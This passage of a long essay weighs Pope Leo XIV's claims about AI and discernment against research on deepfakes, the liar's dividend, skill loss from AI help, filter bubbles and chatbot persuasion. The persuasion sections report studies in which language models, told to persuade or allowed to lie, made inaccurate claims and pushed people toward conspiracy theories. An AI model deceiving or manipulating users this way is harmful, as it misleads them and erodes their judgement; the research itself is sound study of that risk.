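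Participants in the experiment by Xue and colleagues predicted their average score almost exactly, but they overestimated their rank among other people by nearly 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain about individual clips were more willing to share them and more inclined to call them human-made. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were also more overconfident, so education meant as a remedy could do harm if it made students feel expert without making them more accurate.

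In real life, people seldom check a recording for signs of AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) looks at comments on AI-generated recordings from the war in Sudan. Under one fake, 37% of the comments expressed distrust of the source and 15.1% expressed support for the man in the recording, while only 10.3% mentioned AI. Commenters generally rejected the fakes, but mostly because the story clashed with their politics, so they would probably have rejected an equally unwelcome genuine recording. They did well by the usual measure of whether people reject fakes, but they hardly exercised discernment in Leo's sense of freely seeking what is true.

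Machines can detect some fakes better than people can. In *Is this real?*, participants performed near chance on images of faces and tended to call them real, while a trained detector classified nearly all of them correctly. Rini objects to relying on such detectors because forgers can train their own software to evade them. She adds that corrections rarely spread as far as the original fake.

### Warnings that people believe and ignore

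*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which 175, 275 and 223 participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The confession still influenced their judgements of guilt, even when they believed the warning.

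*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a related set of experiments in which discrediting a fake witness did not strengthen the deepfake warning. An earlier attempt to lower the witness's credibility by giving him an Indian accent had also failed. Participants found him more reliable with that accent than with a British one, and gave higher ratings of guilt after watching that version.

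PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which a fabricated video of Nancy Pelosi lowered her supporters' opinion of her, even when they didn't believe the video. A fact-check did not restore their opinion. But the video did not make participants more favourable to the Capitol riot.

These findings are easy to overinterpret. Participants who watch a confession and then have to rate the person's guilt have little else to base their rating on, and may assume that the researchers showed them the video for a reason. Outside the laboratory, a juror or voter would hear other evidence. Still, the video influenced participants even though they recognized it as fake, which is a problem for the view that discernment means sorting true from false. Harm to someone's reputation from a video nobody believes is a good example of the distorted relationships that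 Francis warned about.

### The liar's dividend

Guilty people can also benefit from deepfakes by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted this advantage, known as the liar's dividend, in 2019. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans.

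The experiments used real scandals in which one of four politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Participants read about the incident or, in two of the experiments, watched it on video. Some then saw a false denial that the researchers wrote for the politician. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

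| Experiment | Text, "nobody can know" | Text, blame opponents | Video, "nobody can know" | Video, blame opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | No significant rise | No significant rise |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | No significant rise | 0.14 |

Falsely denying a scandal clearly helped the politician when people had only read about it. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response were unwilling to support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. Lying also worked better than apologizing. Denials were much less effective against video, which suggests that in 2021 and 2022 Rini's backstop was still mostly in place.

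The one exception, in late 2022, may be an early sign that this pattern is weakening. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the second experiment also came just after an election, when partisan feelings are strong, and the denials for text and video were worded differently.

The newest test suggests the opposite for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected that some of the American participants had already known the videos. They therefore showed 182 people in a German sample genuine footage of two little-known US state politicians slurring their words as if drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. They rated one politician's leadership at 4.39 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after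 the apology. The other politician's ratings were 4.07 and 3.01.

These differences are large, but an apology admits to being drunk at work, so they may be due as much to the apology lowering the ratings as to the lie raising them. The American experiments with video compared lying with silence. The German sample was also small, young and mostly students, and the participants were judging slurred speech in English. The experiment does establish that the claim made people more inclined to think the genuine video was manipulated. But this suspicion explains only about a sixth of the lie's advantage in leadership ratings, so some people apparently prefer a politician who denies everything, whatever they think of the evidence.

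Neither team found that a false denial lowered people's trust in the media. This is some evidence against Rini's prediction that distrust will become general, though she expects that to happen after repeated scandals, and the participants saw only one or two. Grohmann and colleagues did find that participants who thought the genuine video was fake trusted the media less, but lower trust could be either a cause or a result of that mistake.

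### Where doubting readers go

People who become unsure what to believe might give up on the news or turn to a source they trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected newspaper in Munich. In early 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short quiz. Half had to say which pictures AI had generated. The others saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say where each was taken.

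Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, when guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Afterwards they were about 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation than the other group, and they trusted every news source less, including the *Süddeutsche*. The working paper puts the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations, but Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), presenting the experiment the following July, put it at about half that.

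Yet they read more of the newspaper. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues argue that AI makes all news less reliable but harms a careful newspaper less than its rivals, so its relative value rises even as readers trust it less. The readers' behaviour illustrates Habgood-Coote's point, since people who can no longer rely on a picture rely more on its publisher.

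The experiment doesn't show what less committed readers would do. Heavy readers accounted for the extra visits, and light readers did not change their habits. The comparison group rated their trust in the *Süddeutsche* at 2.9 out of 3, so these people already had a news source they trusted. By February 2026, in a smaller survey of 1,683 people, the quiz no longer affected concern about misinformation.

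In Munich, doubt led people back to a source they already trusted, a newspaper that checks its facts. Someone who trusts a partisan channel might do the same and end up knowing less. Returning to already trusted sources is one way that weaker discernment (premise 3) could lead to closed circles (premise 4).

### Elections and wars

Audits of the 2024 elections found little of the disruption that many people had expected from deepfakes. The Alan Turing Institute in London confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation in Britain's general election campaign and 11 in the French and European ones, and found no sign that they changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections, though the company has an interest in reporting a low figure. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan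 examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and forgers could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

These audits are good evidence against the idea that a few fakes can easily swing an election. They are weaker evidence about trust, because counting viral fakes doesn't show how many genuine recordings people dismissed. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd in a photograph taken at Detroit's airport. The claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, but a recording of a private meeting would have had no such support.

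The audits also describe the tools of 2024. Veo 3 and Sora 2 came out the following year, and campaigns for the 2026 midterms soon used such tools. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video that appeared to show the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer grinning as he spoke words he had really said, but only to a print reporter. A small label in the corner disclosed the use of AI. A count of false statements would exclude the video because the quotation was genuine, even though viewers saw Schumer give a performance that never took place.

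War makes forgery easier because few independent witnesses can reach the scene and people want news at once. When Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, BBC Verify found AI-generated videos of Iranian missiles and of destruction in Israel. The three most popular fakes it found had more than 100 million views combined. Some of those viewers surely recognized a fake, but the scale was still much larger than in Britain a year earlier, where there were only a handful of cases. The software had improved further by the time Leo criticized the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026. This evidence, along with the reviewers' mistakes about real crisis footage and the comments from Sudan, suggests that the reassuring audits of 2024 are a poor guide to wartime.

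### Fakes of the pope

Leo has been the subject of deepfakes himself. Within weeks of his election in May 2025, a video circulated in which he seemed to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, at length. The Vatican's news service announced that it was fake. AFP then found dozens of YouTube and TikTok accounts publishing invented papal sermons.

In an interview with the journalist Elise Ann Allen that year, Leo recalled that somebody had asked him whether he was all right after falling down a flight of stairs. He hadn't fallen, but a convincing fake video showed him doing so. He also said he had refused to authorize an artificial version of himself that would have given website visitors a personal audience.

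The video about Traoré misrepresented the pope's view of a government, and the fake fall down the stairs alarmed someone about his health. An authorized avatar would have deceived nobody, so Leo's refusal to allow one fits his wider objection to simulated persons better than a concern about false evidence.

A pope's statements are also easier to check than most people's because the Vatican publishes his speeches. This helps expose an invented sermon but is less useful for checking a remark he may have made off the cuff. The same difficulty applies to whether Leo spoke in Yaoundé of reality giving way to its simulation, and a recording would settle the question only for people who trusted it.

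### Labels and proof of origin

In January 2026, Leo asked for clear labels on AI content, protection for the work of journalists, openness about sources, and education that helps people guard their faces and voices against misuse.

The European Union has made labelling a legal duty in some cases. Article 50 of its AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires the following:

- Companies that offer systems such as chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
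- Companies that offer systems for generating text, sound, images or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though for satire and art a discreet notice will do.
- Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

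In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market some extra months to add the machine-readable marks. The larger gap is that the duty to disclose a deepfake does not cover a person acting in a non-professional capacity, and a foreign propagandist can ignore it.

Whether a label works depends on what it is for. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed the label on a policy message, yet the message persuaded them just as much. That isn't obviously a failure, because learning who wrote an argument for a policy doesn't make the argument better or worse. A fake confession, by contrast, is worthless as evidence once we know that nobody confessed, so the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky count more heavily against labels.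 Even there, the label was accurate, but it didn't undo the impression the confession had made.

If most AI videos are labelled, viewers may also mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording, and people who want to deceive them are the least likely to add a label.

An alternative is to mark what is genuine. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera can attach a digital signature to a photograph or video at the time of recording, and editing software can add a signed note of each change. A viewer's software can then check whether the file has been altered since the last signature. This doesn't prove that the caption is accurate, because a camera can also sign footage of a staged atrocity. Many websites also remove this information from uploaded files, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

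The signature is only as trustworthy as the camera makers and newsrooms behind it, so the viewer is again relying on a practice, as Habgood-Coote says viewers always have. It could help a newspaper show that its pictures are authentic. It would be less useful to a witness in Sudan with an old phone, whose genuine video would be unsigned and might look more suspicious than it does now.

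## Discernment, and whether AI weakens it

Fakes make the evidence people judge by less reliable, but premise 3 also concerns their ability to judge. That ability could weaken if people fall out of practice, or if AI is too persuasive for them to resist. Researchers have run experiments on both possibilities, but few test discernment in Leo's sense.

### What Leo means by discernment

Leo XIV locates discernment in the conscience, which he calls an "inner sanctuary" where people are drawn by the voice of God. He says that a conscience that is "enlightened and rightly formed" leads to coherent action toward the good, justice and peace. Discernment is thus a trained ability, distinct from intelligence, to judge what is true and good in a particular case.

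Suppose Samuel, a young official in Yaoundé, receives scanned invoices that seem to show his superior stealing. He needs fact-checking skill to find out whether the invoices are authentic. He needs critical thinking, the ability to assess whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, to see that even authentic invoices might have an innocent explanation. He needs what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to act well where no rule settles the matter, to decide whether to go to the auditor, the press or his superior. Discernment in Leo's sense includes all of these. It also requires Samuel to notice that he would like his superior's job, and to ask whether that is why he finds the invoices so convincing.

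Aristotle thought nobody could have practical wisdom without good character, so non-believers can treat practical wisdom as a close equivalent of discernment. The main difference is that, for Leo, a person's conscience answers to God.

Researchers can measure fact-checking skill fairly well and critical thinking in part. Studies of misinformation use the word "discernment" to mean how much more readily people believe true headlines than false ones. Practical wisdom is much harder to test, and no experiment can show whether someone's conscience is rightly formed. The trials of flattering chatbots, in which people became less willing to apologize, arguably come closer to what Leo means by the word than headline tests do.

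Before he discusses AI, Leo says that people now casually approve of practices they once found unacceptable, and he attributes this partly to social changes, economic pressures and political forces. If he is right, people's moral judgement was already getting worse for other reasons, and it will be hard to tell how much AI has worsened it.

### Skills that people stop practising

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on disuse. American adults worked on fraction problems or reading questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. The table shows the results for those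 three questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants who had an AI could easily solve that many. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. For the second experiment, the team tested everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

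How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, which never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. The few who ignored the AI solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, although neither had any help. They were presumably abler or keener from the start, and those who asked for answers may have been less keen.

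The experiments also measured motivation as much as ability. Participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and they had just lost a tool that made the work easy. An adult who doesn't bother to solve a fraction problem in those circumstances hasn't lost the ability to solve it. Liu and colleagues tested people right after taking the tool away, so they don't know how long the effect lasts.

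Trials with students provide stronger evidence about learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version of the AI that guided students through the work did less harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse on later tests.

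The evidence is thinner for professional work. In a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). A multicentre study of colonoscopies raised the concern that doctors lose skill after working with AI, but it was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Two other studies often cited in this debate are weaker still. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed office workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, which doesn't show that they became worse at it. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT, but their sample was small.

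Some experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better on a follow-up exercise without it than those who hadn't, and more educated participants did no worse. The follow-up came straight after the main task and didn't require the same skills, so it is weak evidence of learning. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help did worse once it was gone. But how much reasoning they had still done themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked for help.

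So the harm depends on the task and on how people use the tool, and nobody has followed a large group long enough to see the effects of years of use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI reliably improves performance while people have it. But for general-purpose assistants, no study it reviews has linked, on a meaningful scale, how people used the AI to what those same people later remembered and could do without it.

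Most of these trials also show people failing to acquire a skill, whereas "weakens" suggests losing one. The distinction matters less for Leo's audience, because students are supposed to be acquiring skills. A more serious limitation is that someone can be very good at fractions and still be very bad at judging what to believe.

### A month of judging the news with AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing premise 3 directly. In the study, 67 people in the United States and Britain took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of any mistakes, and afterward judged new items alone.

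With the chatbot, people's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average, and those who had started out wrong changed their verdict in 81% of conversations. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell over the month and was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

The study supports Leo less strongly than it appears to, because it had no comparison group that judged the news for a month without AI. Boredom or harder items could account for some of the decline. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could easily be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent on the AI or tired within each session and partly recovered before the next. If so, the study shows a temporary decline more than a weakened ability. It does show fairly clearly that a month of expert correction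 taught people nothing they could use on their own.

Nearly all of the decline came from fabricated items, which people became more likely to accept as real. They recognized real news about as well as before, so they had not become generally suspicious.

Deferring to the chatbot was also always the best policy in this study, because Rani and colleagues had removed the six items it misjudged before the study began, leaving 49 that it got right. Outside the laboratory, chatbots are sometimes wrong, and knowing when to doubt them is an important part of good judgement. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024) that included mistaken advice. In that experiment, imperfect fact-checks from a language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using it.

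The style of the conversations may matter too. People whose chatbot more often asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before the AI joined in, while those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations among a few dozen people, and a chatbot may ask more questions of someone who already reasons well. But they are consistent with the results on hints and with the school trial, in which the AI that guided students did less harm.

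### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Leo describes digital environments as "structured to persuade". A feed persuades mainly by keeping people looking at it, which doesn't require changing their opinions. Chatbots can be instructed to change people's opinions, and researchers have studied how well they do it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, a conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people about nine points toward the model's assigned position.

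In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive, though many people fear that AI will persuade by studying each person's weaknesses. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect on small models. The team built a reward model that scored replies by how far they were likely to change someone's mind, and at each turn sent the highest-scoring of at least twelve drafts. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

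The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that factual claims also mattered more than psychological manipulation in a separate study of elections.

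This is less reassuring than it sounds, because accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

However, the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones.

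Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly help. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited it to replies as short and slow as a human's. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

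That result matters for premise 3 because it suggests that AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, and that a fast enough human would have the same advantage. People have little time to weigh one claim before the next dozen arrive. They were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

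The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still larger than the human persuaders' remaining effect. A single conversation thus has little lasting effect, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and no trial has measured what repeated persuasion does.

Elections are a harder test because voters usually have firm opinions about candidates. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants talked with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, and their preferences shifted more than they typically do after a video advertisement. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according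 to a summary of the paper. The models' inaccuracies were uneven although they were told to be truthful, so voters could end up with a one-sided set of errors. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and voters might react differently in an actual campaign.

Studies disagree on whether conversation with an AI is more persuasive than a written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic text. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. Their experiments were far larger, so their result probably deserves more weight, but the size of the advantage may depend on what the AI does with the extra time a conversation gives it.

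### The same skill, for and against the truth

The best-known experiment on AI and belief seemed to show that chatbots improve people's judgement. In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory, and GPT-4 answered each person's reasons with evidence. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later. Follow-up work found that the effect disappeared when the AI had to argue without using counterevidence. People who believed in conspiracies were evidently more open to facts than many psychologists had thought.

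Facts are scarce just after a shocking event, when new conspiracy theories spread fastest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run in this period, within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in their own theories by about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with conversations about something else. They also lowered belief more than a sheet of the known facts did.

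After the attempt on Trump's life, almost nothing was known about the gunman, and the debunking AI relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often asked people what would change their minds, recommended credible sources and pointed out that unanswered questions don't prove a plot. These are habits of good judgement, and they may have lasted. When police found a second gunman near Trump two months later, the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people were about half as high among people who had talked with the AI as among others.

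After Kirk's death, more was known and the AI argued mainly from evidence. A month later, its conversations had made no significant difference to what people believed about a shooting at a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower. Questions may have taught people something that facts did not, but this is only a hypothesis, because the events differed in many ways and only the Kirk follow-up was planned and registered in advance.

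A related team has since shown that the same kind of AI can also make people believe conspiracy theories (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, and the researchers corrected any falsehoods afterwards. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

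| AI model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, allowed to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to lie | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to lie | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to lie | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the same model was allowed to lie, it moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it, and more than nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants in the GPT-4o experiment even rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it.

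This changes what the 2024 result means. Someone who gives up a false belief after talking to a chatbot benefits by believing something truer. But if the chatbot would have convinced the same person of the opposite just as easily, most of the credit belongs to whoever instructed it. Good judgement should respond differently to good and bad reasons, but on average these participants' private beliefs responded in almost the same way to both.

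They did show some discernment in other ways. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. When Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post, those who had talked with a debunking AI were much less willing to share a post supporting the theory, while an AI arguing for the theory had little effect on what people would share. Perhaps they worried about looking foolish, but even that helps keep falsehoods from spreading.

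None of this shows that AI *weakens* the capacity to judge, since the participants may have been equally easy to persuade before chatbots existed. The persuasion experiments better support a more modest reading of premise 3, in which people's ability to judge stays the same but fails more often because AI is more persuasive than what they faced before. That reading doesn't depend on simulation. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and a library of well-chosen half-truths could also mislead them, though more slowly.

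### Whether education is the remedy

The simplest form of the humanistic education Leo recommends would be to tell people that somebody is trying to influence them, but this seems to do little. The voters in the election experiments knew the AI's purpose and still changed their minds, as did readers who believed the label on an AI-written policy message.

Specific correction works much better. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants whom GPT-4o had persuaded of a conspiracy then talked with another copy of it, which rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 15 points and ended slightly lower than it began. But the correction came within minutes and from another AI, and a person who needs a second chatbot to recover from the first hasn't become more discerning.

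General education offers a little protection, but a degree alone doesn't seem to provide the discernment Leo wants. Across their four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were only slightly harder to persuade, while age and political views made no reliable difference. People who used AI often were more resistant, and people who trusted it were easier to persuade in either direction. Experience may teach users when to be sceptical, or sceptical people may just use AI differently.

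More targeted training has had some success, according to the review of earlier research by Rani and colleagues:

- Lessons on common fallacies, such as attacking a speaker instead of the argument, help people spot fake news. This is about the closest any of the research comes to a traditional humanities course.
- Prompting people to stop and think lowers their belief in false headlines, and reminding them about accuracy makes them more careful about what they share.
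- Prebunking, which shows people a weakened example of a misleading technique before they meet the real thing, has shown promise. But teachers have to anticipate the technique, and the benefit often doesn't extend to other kinds of misinformation.

Rani and colleagues describe most of these methods as one-off exercises that seldom engage with how a person reasons. Universities teach students for years, and Leo expects professors to form them partly by personal example. Short trials can't show whether that works, but they suggest that teaching a few tricks for spotting fakes would fall well short of what he wants.

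Training could also make people trust everything less. Suppose a student believes 70% of the true headlines she sees and 40% of the false ones. After an alarming lesson about fakes, she believes 55% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, her accuracy is 65% both before and after the lesson. But if nine in ten of the headlines she normally sees are true, her accuracy falls from 69% to 57%, because she now rejects more true headlines. The quiz in Munich similarly made readers trust even their own careful newspaper less. A good course would therefore also have to teach students what deserves their trust.

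Developers may be able to do more than education can, and faster. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies and remained about as effective at debunking them. Sometimes, when told to defend a theory, it ended up arguing against it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies even when the researchers allowed it to lie, and people who talked with it believed them less afterward. An improvement like this protects every user of a model, including those who will never go to university, whereas Leo's speech puts the whole burden on education.

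But relying on developers gives them a lot of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for, even if everybody had equal access to the models. A student who had learned to ask who owns a system and how it earns money would at least think to look for this. That is a good argument for Leo's emphasis on economics and power, which an ordinary lesson on fact-checking would probably leave out.

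Humanistic education may also help where truthfulness rules fail. When instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracies by almost five points, and it seems to have done so partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who checked each line of the conversation might find nothing to correct. Historians and literary critics train students to notice such omissions by asking what a source leaves out and why the material is arranged as it is. These studies did not test whether such training protects people from a persuasive chatbot, but it is a more plausible defence than learning to spot visual errors in AI-generated images, such as extra fingers.

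However, the students would have to do the reading and arguing themselves. The education Leo recommends consists largely of essays and difficult books, and a chatbot can write the essays and summarize the books. If the school trials are a guide, students who let it do this will hand in better work but learn less. A university that wants to form discerning people therefore has to decide which work students must do unaided and how to check that they did, perhaps by asking them to defend their essays aloud.

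## Bubbles: whether people stop meeting outside views

In premise 4, Leo XIV expects that once people's judgement weakens, their social bonds will close into "self-referential circuits that no longer expose us to reality", leaving them in bubbles "impermeable to one another". A circle can be closed either because its members never hear outside views or because they hear and dismiss them.

### Unheard voices and distrusted ones

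The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), argues that echo chambers and bubbles are separate problems with separate remedies. In an epistemic bubble, outside views are missing, by accident or by design. He gives his own Facebook feed as an example. He chose most of his contacts because he liked them, then came to rely on them for news. If they were all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, he would hear a lot about opera but might not learn that his country was sliding into fascism.

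People in an echo chamber hear outside views, but they have already learned to distrust whoever holds them. Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of American conservative talk radio. The host Rush Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media so consistently that his listeners had reason to discount almost every source except him and a few allies.

Exposure to outside views can cure a bubble, because its members lack information and have no particular reason to reject it. In an echo chamber, exposure may do nothing or make matters worse. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who warns his followers that outsiders will call them a cult. When outsiders do, the followers trust him more because his prediction came true.

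His real example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer went in with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up. Other believers on his online forum decided he was a paid actor, so they took his failure as further proof of the conspiracy.

Leo's phrase "no longer expose us" describes an epistemic bubble. "Impermeable" fits an echo chamber better, because outside information easily enters a bubble once somebody supplies it. The sense of threat in premise 5 is also closer to distrust than to ignorance. Leo seems to have both problems in mind, but he doesn't explain how people get from one to the other.

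Most researchers have measured exposure to outside views, but someone can read the other side's newspaper every morning and believe none of it. Nguyen criticizes social scientists who find that people use varied media and conclude that echo chambers don't exist.

### What Facebook users saw

The best exposure data come from the 2020 American presidential election. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had access to data on every American adult who used Facebook at least once a month. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, but Meta could not block publication. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers classified pages and groups by the politics of the people who followed, joined or shared them.

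The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. So most people's feeds leaned towards their own side, but few contained only like-minded sources.

These percentages are based on who posted something, regardless of what it said. A conservative uncle's holiday photographs count as like-minded content for his conservative niece. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and news made up about the same share. This broad measure suits Leo's claim quite well, since he is talking about social bonds as well as political information.

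Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. For three months around the election, Facebook showed some of them less content from like-minded sources, which fell to 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% for the other volunteers. None of the eight political attitudes and beliefs the team had chosen in advance changed measurably, and the data rule out all but small effects.

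This counts against the simple idea that a somewhat more open feed quickly makes people more open-minded. But the volunteers had already used Facebook for years, and they could hear about the election elsewhere. The reduction also mostly added content from sources without a clear leaning, and only a little more from the other side. If some users were in echo chambers, Nguyen would expect exposure to outside views to do little for them anyway. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites a field experiment on Twitter in which seeing opposing views made some users more polarized.

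Newer studies suggest that people's online surroundings are even more open, though each covers only part of the question. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that over 80% of political content on Facebook comes from sources that aren't explicitly political, so researchers who count only visits to political pages miss most of it. A gardening group may expose its members to a neighbour's views on immigration, but the data don't show whether members of such groups differ much in their politics.

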